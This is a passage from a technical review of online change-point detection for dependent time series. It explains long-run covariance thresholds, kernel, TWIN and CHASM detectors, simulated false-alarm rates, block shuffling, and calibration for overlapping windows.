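where $k$ is the number of readings since monitoring began, $c$ is a constant still to be set, and $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. With their usual choice of $\beta = 0.95$, the boundary falls almost in inverse proportion to the window length, so a short window needs a large discrepancy. It also rises slowly as monitoring continues. With $m = 300$, a short window of a given length needs a discrepancy about 4.6 times as large at reading 30,000 as at reading 300.

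The rise makes it possible to bound the probability of false alarm (PFA), because any such bound requires stronger evidence for later alarms. In theory, it adds little delay. For the full scheme and a change of fixed size, the bound on the delay grows like $(m+k_*)^{0.048}$ times $\log m$ when $\beta = 0.95$, where $k_*$ is the number of monitored readings before the change. If $m$ stays the same and $m + k_*$ grows a hundredfold, the bound grows by about 25%. The bound contains an unspecified constant, so it can't be used to predict how many readings the delay will last.

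### Why the threshold needs the long-run covariance

The constant $c$ depends on how far $U$ strays by chance, and dependence affects this in two ways.

One is that averages become noisier. The variance of an average of $n$ independent readings is the variance of one reading divided by $n$. For dependent readings, the numerator is instead the long-run variance, which adds up the covariances at all time lags:

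$$\sigma^2_{LR} = \sum_{r=-\infty}^{\infty} \operatorname{Cov}(x_0, x_r).$$

For an AR(1) process whose readings have variance 1, this sum is $(1+\phi)/(1-\phi)$. It equals 3 for $\phi = 0.5$ and 19 for $\phi = 0.9$, so an average of 1,900 readings with $\phi = 0.9$ is about as uncertain as an average of 100 independent ones.

Dependence also biases $U$ upward. Neighbouring readings resemble each other, so the average distance within a short window is too small. For normal readings with variance 1, the average distance is 1.13 between two independent readings but 0.36 between neighbours with $\phi = 0.9$. If the recent window holds two readings, $U$ averages about 0.77 instead of 0 when nothing has changed.

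Boniece and colleagues handle both effects by decomposing $h$ into features, which are functions $\phi_1, \phi_2, \dots$ of a single reading. One feature might separate high readings from low ones, and another might separate the middle from the extremes. Apart from a correction for pairs of a reading with itself, $U$ is a weighted sum of squared differences between the two windows' average features. Its behaviour under normal conditions therefore depends on the long-run covariance matrix of the features, whose entries add up the covariances between $\phi_\ell(x_0)$ and $\phi_{\ell'}(x_r)$ over all lags $r$. They estimate the threshold from the historical sample as follows:

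1. Calculate $h$ for every pair of historical readings and centre the resulting table so that every row and column averages zero.
2. Take the leading eigenvectors of the table. Their entries approximate the value of each feature at each reading.
3. Compute the covariances of these values at successive lags and add them up, with weights that fall in a straight line to zero at a cutoff.
4. Simulate many Brownian motions with this covariance, apply the detector's formula to each, and set $c$ so that 5% of the simulated paths cross the boundary.

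With 300 historical readings, their default rule uses 26 features and a cutoff of 34 lags. A shorter cutoff would leave out some real dependence, while a longer one would add noise from covariances that the sample is too small to estimate well. With one reading a minute, this cutoff could not account for a daily cycle, which appears at a lag of 1,440.

The theorem that justifies this procedure requires dependence to fade over time. If every random shock more than $r$ steps back were replaced with a fresh one, the current reading would change, and these changes, raised to a suitable power, must have a finite sum over all $r$. In an AR(1) process, the change is $\phi^r$ times the difference between two independent readings, or about half a percent of that difference when $\phi = 0.9$ and $r = 50$. Under this condition, the chance of a false alarm approaches the chosen level as the historical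 sample grows, whether monitoring ends or continues forever.

Ryabko's theorems show that some condition of this kind is unavoidable, but it does not limit the error at any particular sample size. The two-valued series that switches once in 10,000 readings on average satisfies the condition, yet the false-alarm rate approaches 5% only once the historical sample is long enough to contain many switches.

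### False alarms and delays in simulation

Boniece and colleagues tested the full scheme on four kinds of series that never change. Two were AR(1) processes with $\phi = 0.5$, one with Laplace noise, which has heavier tails than normal noise, and one with Student's $t_3$ noise, whose tails are heavier still. In the third, the coefficient was 0.2 after a negative or zero reading and 0.6 after a positive one. The fourth was a GARCH process, in which large moves tend to follow large moves. The table gives the percentage of 2,000 streams with a false alarm, against a target of 5%, when monitoring lasted five times as long as the historical sample. The first figure in each cell is for a detector applied to single readings, and the second is for one applied to pairs of neighbouring readings.

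| Series | $m = 100$ | $m = 300$ | $m = 500$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1), Laplace noise | 4.7 / 5.0 | 5.6 / 5.9 | 5.4 / 5.6 |
| AR(1), $t_3$ noise | 5.1 / 5.1 | 5.5 / 5.7 | 6.2 / 5.2 |
| Coefficient 0.2 or 0.6 | 6.2 / 6.6 | 7.1 / 6.4 | 6.5 / 5.2 |
| GARCH | 2.1 / 1.8 | 4.5 / 4.1 | 5.0 / 4.2 |

These rates are close to the target, although chance variation of about half a percentage point does not explain 7.1%. The experiment is an easy test, partly because the dependence is moderate: even the coefficient of 0.6 applies only part of the time. Boniece and colleagues also chose their rule for the number of features and the cutoff because it gave stable rates on models like these.

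Calibration gets harder as the readings become more complex. For a 50-dimensional series with 500 historical readings, the default distance effectively uses 473 features, compared with 47 for a single AR(1) series. 500 readings are too few to estimate a covariance matrix for 473 features. Smoother similarity functions reduced the number to between 73 and 136 and gave false-alarm rates of 1.5% to 5.2% on four high-dimensional series.

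The main experiment on detection delay used 300 historical readings and 800 monitored readings, with a change after the 300th monitored reading. The full scheme typically detected the change fastest, followed by the Page-type scheme and then the classical one. The full scheme was also typically faster than detectors designed for changes in the mean, even when only the mean changed. Page-type monitoring may still be useful for gradual changes, because it never adds later readings to its reference.

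The thresholds in this comparison came from simulations of the true normal process, which is unknown in practice. The reported delays exclude missed changes and streams with an alarm before the change, both of which are reported separately. Every detector had a 5% chance of a false alarm over the 800 readings, but the detectors spread this risk differently over time. By reading 300, the full scheme applied to pairs had raised false alarms in 4% to 5% of streams, compared with 0.4% to 2.1% for TWIN, a rival detector. Taking more of the risk early probably helped the full scheme detect a change at that point. In a further test with 100 historical readings and a large jump in the mean, TWIN was the fastest when the change came after 1,000 or 10,000 readings.

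Monitoring long streams this way takes a lot of computation, because the number of distances to compute grows with the square of the record's length. A year of one-minute readings would need about $1.4 \times 10^{11}$ distances.

### Two windows of equal length

*TWIN* (Bastian and Kutta, 2025) compares the last $\ell$ readings with the first $\ell$, for every $\ell$ up to half the record, or with the average of the whole training sample when $\ell$ is shorter than that sample. The main version looks for a change in the mean. Its score is the difference between the sums, divided by $\sqrt{\ell}$, the scale of the difference's chance variation, and by a logarithmic term that allows for the number of comparisons. If the mean jumps by $\Delta$, the score after $d$ changed readings is about $\Delta\sqrt{d}$ divided by this term. The detection delay therefore grows only with the logarithm of the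 time before the change, whereas for the common older methods it can grow in proportion to that time.

The difference is large for late changes. In one simulation, the training sample had 100 readings, neighbouring readings had a correlation of 1/3, and the mean rose by half a standard deviation after 1,600 monitored readings. When monitoring ended 400 readings later, TWIN had raised an alarm in 95.4% of streams. Each of five older methods had done so in at most 5.6%, about as often as without a change.

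The theory for mean changes covers dependent readings. As in the kernel method, the monitor estimates the long-run variance and simulates the threshold. The theory also requires sums of readings to have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. In simulations with a training sample of 100, a target false-alarm rate of 5% and the same correlation of 1/3, the actual rate was 5.6% for normal noise and 81.7% for $t_3$ noise. With such heavy tails, a single outlier in a very short window is enough to cross the threshold.

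Bastian and Kutta therefore offer an adaptive version that measures a window's length by the squared deviations inside it instead of by the number of readings. An outlier makes its window longer by this measure, so it no longer looks like a rapid change. The adaptive version's false-alarm rates in the same two cases were 3.3% and 1.9%.

When each reading is a single number, TWIN can also test for any change in the marginal distribution. For every value, this version compares the share of readings at or below it in the two windows. If readings are independent and their distribution is continuous, the threshold is the same whatever that distribution is, so one simulation gives the threshold for every stream. This no longer works when readings are dependent, because the noise in the shares then depends on how often two readings some steps apart both fall below given values, which varies from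 one process to another. Conformal methods have the same problem.

Another way to set a threshold is to resample scores from a normal period. Nie and Yue (2026), in *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features*, build artificial change-free records from randomly chosen blocks of consecutive scores, which preserves the dependence within each block, and set the threshold from these records. Their score summarises the geometric shape of the readings in each window, but it is trained on examples of both the normal and the changed state, so it suits a known fault better than an unknown change.

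### Currency, electricity and flights

Boniece and colleagues also applied their method to three sets of records, with a 5% limit on false alarms in each case.

For the dollar-yen exchange rate, the historical sample was 125 daily returns up to 30 June 2025. The detector first raised an alarm in early June 2026, shortly after the Japanese authorities intervened to support the yen. TWIN and another detector for mean changes raised no alarm. The intervention could explain this one alarm in one series, but so could chance or a slower change that had built up earlier.

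The electricity example used records from the Electric Reliability Council of Texas, which manages most of the state's grid. Each day's observation combined 24 hourly errors in the demand forecast with 24 hourly gaps between real-time and day-ahead prices, and $h$ was designed to respond to changes in how the two curves vary together. With 183 historical days, the detector raised an alarm on 13 September 2021, the day before Hurricane Nicholas made landfall, while the detector for mean changes raised none. Before Winter Storm Uri, the new detector raised an alarm on 10 February 2021, a day after the detector for mean changes.

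The flight data covered the 50 busiest US airports on four airlines. Flights vary with the season and the day of the week, so Boniece and colleagues first fitted a calendar pattern and a simple autoregressive model to the 2019 data, then monitored the residuals from 1 March 2020 onwards. The detector for cancellation rates raised an alarm on 18 March, a week after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. The detector for each route's share of flights raised one on 24 March, and the detector for the overall shape of the network on 26 March. In a separate run on 2025 data, the three detectors raised alarms between 7 June and 2 July, but no dated event was available to check them against.

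These cases show that the method can run on curves and networks. They provide little evidence about its error rates, since most of the periods were chosen because of a known event and there are too few to count false alarms or misses.

The flight example also strains an assumption of the theory. One result allows the monitor to estimate a transformation, such as a calendar pattern, from the historical sample and then hold it fixed, but it assumes that the number of estimated coefficients stays constant as the sample grows. The route detector estimates five calendar coefficients for each of 1,225 airport pairs, or 6,125 in all, from 365 days.

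The assumption that the historical sample is homogeneous is harder to repair. If the sample contains an undetected fault, the detector treats the fault as normal. If the sample leaves out a season, the detector raises false alarms, as in the heat-pump example. A calendar model helps with patterns that repeat, but a single year of history cannot show how much one winter differs from another.

### When only the dependence changes

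The guarantees for detecting a change require $F_*$ to differ from $F$. In the earlier example, the AR(1) coefficient falls from 0.9 to 0 but the marginal distribution stays the same, so the true discrepancy between the distributions of single readings is zero. The long-run variance, however, falls from 19 to 1. Window averages therefore vary less, and a detector of marginal changes will raise fewer alarms after the change. If the coefficient instead rises from 0 to 0.9, window averages vary more than the threshold allows for, and alarms become more frequent.

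In three experiments, Boniece and colleagues kept the mean fixed and changed the dependence. In one, the AR(1) coefficient rose from 0.30 to 0.85, which increases the long-run variance from about 1.9 to 12.3. The other two also made dependence or volatility clustering stronger. Good detection in these experiments does not show that the detector would notice dependence becoming weaker.

The version applied to pairs of neighbouring readings avoids this problem for many changes. If each observation is the pair $(x_t, x_{t-1})$, a change in the relation between neighbours changes the distribution of pairs, and the theory applies as before. This version cannot detect relations that appear only at longer lags, such as coin tosses that copy the toss four places back.

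### Following the rule that carries one reading to the next

CHASM (Khamesi and colleagues) monitors the dependence between readings directly by tracking the largest eigenvalues of $\Theta$, the matrix that maps each vector of readings to the next. An eigenvalue of 0.9 means a disturbance shrinks by 10% at each step, and a complex eigenvalue means it oscillates as it shrinks, as in the earlier rotation example.

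Each new reading triggers four steps:

1. Predict the reading from the previous one with the current estimate of $\Theta$, then correct the estimate according to the error. A forgetting factor $\rho$ gives a reading $j$ steps back a weight of $\rho^j$, so the estimate depends on roughly the last $1/(1-\rho)$ readings. That is 50 readings for $\rho = 0.98$.
2. Compute the largest few eigenvalues of the new estimate.
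3. Match them with the previous ones. Software returns eigenvalues in no fixed order, so CHASM chooses the pairing that minimises the total squared distance between old and new.
4. Subtract the old eigenvalues from the new ones, and average these differences over time with more weight on recent ones. The detector raises an alarm when the average is far from zero compared with its usual variation.

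Estimation noise pushes the eigenvalues in varying directions, so the differences mostly cancel when averaged. After a change, the estimate moves towards the new $\Theta$ and the differences point the same way for many steps. Once the estimate reaches the new $\Theta$, the differences return to zero, so the detector has to raise its alarm during the transition.

The theorems concern the estimate of $\Theta$. If nothing changes and the estimate never forgets old readings, its bias shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ after $n$ readings. With forgetting, the bound on the bias settles at a level proportional to $1-\rho$. An estimate that never forgets is more accurate but reacts slowly. For example, 50 changed readings after 1,000 normal ones make up less than 5% of its data. Forgetting helps the detector react faster but makes false alarms more frequent.

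Khamesi and colleagues tested CHASM on simulated series of 400 readings with a change between readings 120 and 280. They counted an alarm as correct if it came within 50 readings after the change. They measured performance by the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of changes detected. A perfect detector scores 1. The detector closest to CHASM in overall performance came from Tian and Safikhani's *Sequential Change Point Detection in High-dimensional Vector Auto-regressive Models*, and it monitors prediction errors.

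| Simulated series | CHASM | Tian and Safikhani | Best of five others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two variables, normal noise | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Two variables, Student's $t$ noise | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Two variables, Laplace noise | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Two variables, occasional large noise | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Up to 40 variables, two of them linked | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| Up to 40 variables, all linked | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.53 |

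Each figure is the best score over a grid of settings, 80 of them for CHASM. The table therefore shows the methods' performance after tuning on labelled changes, which a monitor facing an unknown change does not have. The advantage under heavy-tailed noise is probably too large for tuning alone to explain.

CHASM had the best score on four of five collections of recorded data. On image sequences that switch subject, it scored 0.87 and the next best method scored 0.67. On sequences of online posts that change topic, the scores were 0.73 and 0.67. Its lead was only 0.01 on surveillance videos of explosions and on encyclopedia articles, far less than the variation between series. On accelerometer recordings of people changing activity, it scored 0.35 and another method scored 0.47.

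The image and text sequences consist of independent items within each segment, so they have no dynamics to change. CHASM can still respond, because its model has no constant term and any nonzero mean affects the estimate of $\Theta$. For one variable with mean $\mu$, variance $\sigma^2$ and coefficient $\phi$, the estimate approaches

$$\frac{\mu^2 + \phi\,\sigma^2}{\mu^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

A jump in the mean can therefore look like a change in dynamics, and a large constant mean can hide a real change. For voltages with a mean of 235 and a standard deviation of 2, a fall in $\phi$ from 0.9 to 0 moves the estimate only from 0.999993 to 0.99993. A monitor would have to subtract the normal mean first, which again requires a historical sample.

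Eigenvalues also omit some of the information in $\Theta$. Suppose two unconnected variables have coefficients of 0.9 and 0, and the coefficients swap. The eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0 both before and after. With noise of variance 1, both estimated eigenvalues are about 0.76 when half of the data in the estimate are new, so an alarm is possible only while the estimate mixes old and new data. This change would be easier to detect from the marginal distributions, because the variances swap too.

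No theorem limits CHASM's false alarms. Khamesi and colleagues take their alarm thresholds from the range used for control charts. The theory for those charts covers independent normal readings. Differences between successive eigenvalue estimates are not independent normal readings, and without forgetting they shrink as the record grows. A user who needs a given average run length (ARL) has to find the threshold by simulation or from a long normal record.

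## Simulations of false alarms in dependent data

Positive dependence makes averages noisier, as the previous section explained, so a threshold that assumes independence is too low. In an AR(1) series with coefficient $\phi$, the size of the effect follows from the noise terms. Each term $w_t$ adds $w_t$ to the current reading, $\phi w_t$ to the next, $\phi^2 w_t$ to the one after that, and so on, for a total of $w_t/(1-\phi)$. The sum of $n$ readings therefore varies about as much as a sum of $n$ independent terms with variance $\sigma^2/(1-\phi)^2$. Ellens, Kuhn and colleagues (2018), in *Changepoint Detection for Dependent Gaussian Sequences*, derive this limit for a wider family of processes. A single reading has variance $\sigma^2/(1-\phi^2)$, so dependence multiplies the variance of a long average by

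$$\frac{\sigma^2/(1-\phi)^2}{\sigma^2/(1-\phi^2)} = \frac{1+\phi}{1-\phi}.$$

A test that raises an alarm when an average is more than 1.96 standard errors from its usual value gives a false alarm 5% of the time if the readings are independent. With $\phi = 0.5$, the true standard error is $\sqrt{3}$ times the one calculated by assuming independence. The threshold is therefore 1.13 true standard errors from the usual value, and a normally distributed average crosses it about 26% of the time.

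| $\phi$ | Variance of a long average, relative to independence | False alarms from a nominal 5% test |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 0.07% |
| 0 | 1 | 5% |
| 0.25 | 1.67 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 26% |
| 0.75 | 7 | 46% |
| 0.9 | 19 | 65% |

Longer records do not help, because the ratio settles at a constant. With a negative coefficient, the test instead raises few false alarms but misses changes that it could have detected.

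Short averages suffer less, because the last few noise terms have not yet had their full effect on the sum. For an average of $n$ readings, the exact ratio is

$$\frac{1+\phi}{1-\phi} - \frac{2\phi\,(1-\phi^n)}{n\,(1-\phi)^2}.$$

With $\phi = 0.9$ and ten readings, it is 7.3 instead of 19.

### Shuffling readings and shuffling blocks

A monitor who does not know the distribution of the readings can shuffle them to set a threshold. If the readings are exchangeable, a statistic that exceeds its value in 95% of the shuffled records is evidence of a change. Dependence invalidates this argument, and Song measured its effect on false alarms.

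Each simulated series had 120 normal readings from an AR(1) process with $\phi = 0.5$ and no change. The test compared the means before and after each of 73 candidate times and kept the largest weighted difference, then repeated this search on each of 199 shuffled copies. It falsely detected a change in 488 of 1,000 series. These series tend to stay above or below their mean for several readings at a time. Shuffling breaks up these runs, so the original series often looks unusual next to its shuffled copies.

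Song then shuffled intact blocks of consecutive readings, which preserves the dependence within each block, and measured how often each version detected a rise of 0.85 halfway through the series.

| What the test shuffles | False alarms | Rises detected |
|---|---|---|
| Single readings | 48.8% | 94.8% |
| Blocks of 5 | 10.4% | 70.4% |
| Blocks of 10 | 7.3% | 56.2% |
| Blocks of 15 | 5.5% | 40.6% |
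| Blocks of 20 | 4.5% | 22.0% |

The 94.8% is of little use, since the same test also raises an alarm on about half of the series that have not changed.

The formula for short averages explains most of the improvement in false alarms. At $\phi = 0.5$ the ratio is 2.2 for an average of 5 readings, 2.6 for 10 and 2.8 for 20, so longer blocks come closer to the full ratio of 3.

The test loses power because blocks of 20 divide the series into only six pieces, which have 720 possible orders. In 72 of these orders, the three blocks from before the rise are still together in one half of the record, so the difference between the halves is exactly as large as in the original. If the statistic peaks at the true change, about 10% of shuffled copies have a statistic at least as large as the original's, and the test cannot reject at the 5% level even if the rise is much larger.

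The right block length depends on the process. At $\phi = 0.9$, an average needs about 142 readings to reach the same share of its limiting variance that 20 readings reach at $\phi = 0.5$, but Song's whole series has only 120 readings. Song notes that the experiment illustrates sensitivity to block length and does not prove that block shuffling is valid for finite samples.

Searching over change times did not inflate these error rates, because every shuffled copy went through the same search. Searching can raise the false-alarm rate even when readings are independent. As noted earlier, thresholds set for a single time gave false-alarm rates of 30% to 51% over the whole search in that case. The rate would have been about 98% if the 73 comparisons had been independent, but comparisons at neighbouring times share nearly all their data, so they tend to give false alarms together. When Song set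 each threshold from the maximum over the whole search, the rates returned to between 4.1% and 6.1%. A detector for dependent data needs to correct for both the dependence and the search.

### Dependence that varies over time

Block shuffling assumes that dependence is similar throughout the record. In *Distributional change point analysis*, Cai, Xu and Zhou (2026) simulated series, some of which violate this assumption. Every variable has a standard normal distribution at every moment, so by their definition nothing changes. The coefficient that links each reading to the previous one is zero in one design, drifts smoothly between 0.2 and 0.8 in a second, and alternates between 0.3 and 0.7 in a third.

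The paper compares its method with three that assume independent readings. One counts links between nearest neighbours, another uses a kernel, and the third, an earlier method by Boniece and colleagues, uses pairwise distances. The series ranged from 400 readings of 80 variables to 2,000 readings of 400 variables. The table gives the range of false-alarm rates over five series lengths, with 200 simulated series for each length. The target rate was 5%.

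| Method | Independent | Drifting coefficient | Alternating coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour links | 5.5–8.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Kernel | 2.0–4.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Pairwise distances | 5.0–7.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Cai and colleagues | 4.0–6.5% | 4.5–6.0% | 4.5–5.5% |

The rates are far above Song's 48.8%, probably because there are so many variables. With 80 independent variables, the squared distance between two unrelated readings averages 160, with a standard deviation of about 25. If neighbouring readings have a correlation of 0.5, their squared distance averages only 80. Almost every reading is clearly closer to its neighbours in time than to the rest, and these methods count that pattern as evidence of a change.

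Cai and colleagues attribute the false alarms to dependence that varies over time. Their experiment includes no series with a constant non-zero coefficient, so it cannot show whether the variation or the dependence itself caused them. Song's result suggests that constant dependence would also have caused many false alarms. Cai and colleagues also did not test versions of the three methods that shuffle blocks of observations.

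Cai and colleagues' method compares the averages of the cosine and sine of randomly weighted sums of two variables in adjacent windows. It sets the threshold in three steps:

1. At each moment, subtract the sum of the next $h$ transformed readings from the sum of the previous $h$. This removes the local average but keeps the short-range dependence.
2. Multiply each of these differences by an independent random normal number, and use the products in the detector's formula in place of the transformed readings.
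3. Repeat the second step 200 times, and choose the threshold that 5% of the resulting maxima exceed.

Because the differences are local, the threshold adjusts to dependence that is stronger in some parts of the record than in others. The length $h$ works much like a block length, and very small values of $h$ caused more false alarms. The supporting theorem assumes that the influence of past shocks fades exponentially, and it holds only in the limit of long series.

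In another experiment, Cai and colleagues simulated series of 800 readings with three changes in the mean and an alternating coefficient. The three competing methods reported 116, 141 and 225 changes on average. They found all three true changes in every series, so they would have scored perfectly in a study that counted only the true changes found. Cai and colleagues' method reported exactly three changes, in the right places, in every series.

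The method is less accurate for some other changes. In series of 400 readings with one change in variance, it located the change to within about 18 readings in 96% of independent series, but in only 80% of series with a drifting coefficient.

### Raising the threshold or dividing by a larger variance

An online detector of changes in mean can allow for dependence by raising its threshold or by dividing its statistic by an estimate of the long-run variance (described in the previous section). The two methods are equivalent for a single series if the estimate is perfect. Yang, Eckley and Fearnhead (2024), in *A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks*, compared them in a network where they are not equivalent.

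Each of 100 sensors adds up its last 100 readings, subtracts the expected total, estimated from a history of 200 readings, and divides by the estimated noise level. It sends the result to a central computer only if it exceeds a local threshold. The computer combines the messages and raises an alarm if the combined value exceeds a global threshold. In the simulations, each sensor's readings followed an AR(1) process with noise of variance 1, and the change came after 5,000 of 10,000 readings.

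The table gives the average detection delay when the mean of every sensor rises by 1. The largest possible delay is 5,000, so an average close to 5,000 means the detector missed nearly every change.

| $\phi$ | No adjustment | Raised thresholds | Long-run variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46 | 46 | 43 |
| 0.25 | 40 | 49 | 57 |
| 0.5 | 33 | 61 | 84 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 499 | 4,980 |

Without an adjustment, the delay appears to shorten as dependence grows, but only because the detector raises alarms almost constantly. Yang and colleagues report false positives of 0.3, 63, 499 and 4,219 for the four coefficients, without defining the unit. These figures cannot be the number of simulations with a false alarm, because only 1,000 were run. They may be the average number of readings before the change at which the statistic exceeded the threshold, in which case the unadjusted detector at $\phi = 0.75$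 was in alarm for most of the normal period. Both adjustments kept the figure below 1 in every reported case.

Dependence itself causes some of the longer delays. At $\phi = 0.75$, the standard error of a long average is four times as large as it would be for independent readings with the same noise. A rise of 1 therefore moves a sensor's average by 2.5 standard errors instead of 10.

The local threshold makes this worse for the version that uses the long-run variance. The detector shrinks its statistics as monitoring continues, by about half after 5,000 readings. With a perfect variance estimate, a changed sensor's statistic would then average about 5.1 at $\phi = 0$, 2.5 at $\phi = 0.5$ and 1.3 at $\phi = 0.75$. The local threshold is 3.44, so at $\phi = 0.75$ almost no sensor reports the change. Raising the thresholds instead detects more changes but sends more messages, 1.26 per time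 step at $\phi = 0.5$ compared with 0.05 for the long-run variance.

For strong dependence, Yang and colleagues recommend fitting an autoregressive model and monitoring its residuals, though they do not simulate this. If the coefficient is known, the residuals $x_t - \phi x_{t-1}$ are independent, so the excess false alarms disappear. But a lasting rise of 1 in the mean raises the first residual by 1 and later ones by only $1-\phi$. At $\phi = 0.75$, the average of 100 residuals again rises by about 2.5 standard errors. Modelling the dependence therefore makes the false-alarm rate predictable, but a change is still harder to detect than it would be in independent readings.

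It can be hard to set an accurate threshold even when the process is known. Ellens and colleagues gave their detector the true coefficient, the true noise level and the size of the change. They used an approximation for long windows to derive a threshold for windows of 50 readings, aiming for a false alarm in 1% of windows. In 300 simulated series per setting, the rate was close to the target for coefficients between about −0.3 and 0.6, but higher outside that range.

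Lowering the target to 0.01%, doubling the window length and ignoring apparent changes in the last 5% of each window reduced the false alarms. For strongly positive autoregressive coefficients, these adjustments sharply increased the detection delay.

### Overlapping windows cause too few alarms

A target false alarm rate of 1% per window does not mean one false alarm per 100 readings. Ellens and colleagues moved their window one reading at a time, so successive windows shared 49 of their 50 readings. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) shows how much this overlap matters even when the readings are independent.

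Their detector compares the most recent $w$ readings with a fixed reference sample. Its statistic is the largest difference, over all values $x$, between the shares of the two samples at or below $x$. They set the threshold so that the first comparison had a 1/1000 chance of a false alarm, and used it for every later comparison. If the comparisons were independent, this would give an average run length (ARL) of 1,000 readings.

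With a window of 100 and a reference sample of 3,000, successive comparisons share 3,099 of their 3,100 readings, so if one raises no alarm, the next is unlikely to. In 250 simulated runs, the actual average run length (ARL) was 11 times the target. With a window of 500, it was 72 times. A larger reference sample did not solve the problem, because with a window of 300 the ARL levelled off at about 32 times the target.

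Many published detectors set their thresholds this way. The method guarantees an ARL of at least 1,000, but a user who accepts one false alarm every 1,000 readings gets a threshold suited to one every 72,000. This unnecessarily high threshold delays detection and causes missed changes, and users can't see the problem in the detector's output.

The formula for the shortest possible delay gives a rough estimate of how much longer detection takes when the ARL is multiplied by 72. The evidence required rises by $\log 72$, or about 4.3 nats. The best detector needs about six more readings to collect this if the mean jumps by 1.2 standard deviations, and about 95 more if it jumps by 0.3. A detector with a fixed window may need more extra readings than this, because it can only use evidence from within its window.

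### Thresholds that allow for the overlap

Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise (2022), in *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates*, correct the error by giving each of the early comparisons its own threshold. They aim for a constant chance $\alpha$ of a false alarm at every reading, given no alarm so far, which makes the ARL $1/\alpha$. With a single threshold, false alarms are more common just after the window first fills than they are later.

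The method uses a large sample of $N$ normal readings and a window of $W$:

1. Draw $2W-1$ readings at random from the sample and treat them as a short artificial stream. The others serve as its reference sample. Repeat this thousands of times.
2. Make the first comparison in every artificial stream, and set the first threshold so that a share $\alpha$ of the streams exceed it.
3. Discard the streams that exceeded it. Make the second comparison in the remaining streams, and set the second threshold so that a share $\alpha$ of these exceed it.
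4. Continue until there are $W$ thresholds, and use the last one for all later comparisons.

Discarding streams mimics the situation of a running detector, which has raised no alarm so far. Cobb and colleagues argue that the thresholds stop changing after $W$ comparisons, because by then the comparisons that involved readings still in the window follow the same pattern every time. This is not quite exact, since older comparisons still have a small indirect influence.

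Keeping the artificial stream separate from its reference sample also matters. If a reading could appear in both, the two samples would look too similar and the thresholds would be too low.

The simulations used 1,000 reference readings, a window of 25, and target ARLs of 128, 256, 512 and 1,024. The ARLs of two existing detectors differed from the target by 19% to 25% on average. One of them takes its threshold from a formula that is accurate only for very high thresholds. For readings spread evenly over a square, its ARL was about 30% above a target of 128 and about 30% below a target of 1,024. With the corrected thresholds, the average error was 1.0% to 1.4%.

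The original version of the other existing detector ran so long without a false alarm that Cobb and colleagues had to shrink its reference sample for the experiments to finish.

The correction gives users the false-alarm rate they choose, and therefore the shortest delay their detector can achieve at that rate. It does not necessarily make a detector better at distinguishing changed data from normal data. When Cobb and colleagues compared the corrected MMD detector with its competitor at equal ARLs, the two had practically the same detection performance.

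Another experiment used medical images, with tissue scans from three hospitals as normal data and scans from a fourth as changed data. With a target ARL of 5,000, the corrected detector averaged 4,949 scans before a false alarm and took an average of 52.8 scans to detect the change.

All this assumes independent readings. The artificial streams consist of randomly chosen readings, so they contain no more dependence than Song's shuffled records, and the thresholds would again be too low for a dependent series. One could instead build each artificial stream from consecutive readings. But 25,000 separate stretches of 49 readings, as many as in Cobb and colleagues' main experiment, would need about 1.2 million normal readings, which would take more than two years to collect at one reading a minute.

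If a detector corrects for neither dependence between readings nor overlap between windows, the dependence causes too many alarms and the overlap causes too few. For some combinations of window length and dependence, these errors may roughly cancel, and a simulation of only such a combination would make the detector look well calibrated.

### From a simulated process to a real stream

The experimenter chose the process in each of these simulations, so the error rates are exact apart from chance variation. Song's 48.8%, for example, has a margin of error of about three percentage points. To apply such a figure to a real stream, one has to know which process the stream resembles.

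Suppose the stream really is an AR(1) process with $\phi = 0.9$ and the monitor estimates the coefficient from 200 normal readings. The standard error of the estimate is about $\sqrt{(1-\phi^2)/200}$, or 0.03. An estimate of 0.9 is compatible with true values from about 0.84 to 0.96, which give variance ratios from about 11 to 50. If the monitor sets its threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate at 0.9 and the true value is 0.96, the actual rate for long averages is about 22%. Twenty thousand readings would reduce the standard error to 0.003, provided the coefficient stays constant.

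A longer record does not help if the monitor fits the wrong kind of model. Suppose that 90% of the variance of a series comes from an AR(1) component with a coefficient of 0.5, and 10% comes from a slow component with a coefficient of 0.999. In one-minute voltage readings, the slow component could be the effect of the weather on demand. The correlation between neighbouring readings is 0.55. An AR(1) model with that coefficient gives a variance ratio of 3.4, but the true ratio for an average of 1,000 readings is about 76. A nominal 5% test based on the model would raise a false alarm about 68% of the time, although the slow component is barely visible in a short record.

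Simulating many processes with a range of coefficients shows how sensitive a detector is to such mistakes, but not how likely each process is for a given stream. Ryabko's results show that the data alone cannot settle this question either, because no record can confirm a limit on how long dependence lasts.

Cai and colleagues also ran the four methods on 21 minutes of recordings from 265 units in the hippocampus of a mouse, divided into 37,985 time steps. Their method reported 50 changes, while the three methods that assume independence reported 1,447, 1,590 and 890. The simulations showed a similar excess, so many of the additional changes are probably spurious. But when they varied their method's two window lengths, only 22 of the 50 changes had a match under every setting. The true number of changes is unknown, so it is impossible to tell from the recording how many of the 50 are real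 or how many others the method missed.

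## Experiments with learned detectors

Raising thresholds and shuffling blocks correct the detector for dependence in the data. Another approach removes the dependence before running the detector. A model learned from normal readings converts the series into values that should be independent and uniform as long as nothing changes, and the detector tests those values. Their distribution is known, so the threshold can come from a standard table instead of an estimate of the long-run variance.

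### Converting a series into noise

Suppose the conditional distribution of the next reading is known and continuous. For each reading, compute

$$u_t = F(x_t \mid x_{t-1}, x_{t-2}, \dots),$$

the probability, given the past, of a reading no higher than the one that arrived. Whatever the past was, $u_t$ is uniform between 0 and 1. It is therefore independent of the past, and the successive values are independent of one another.

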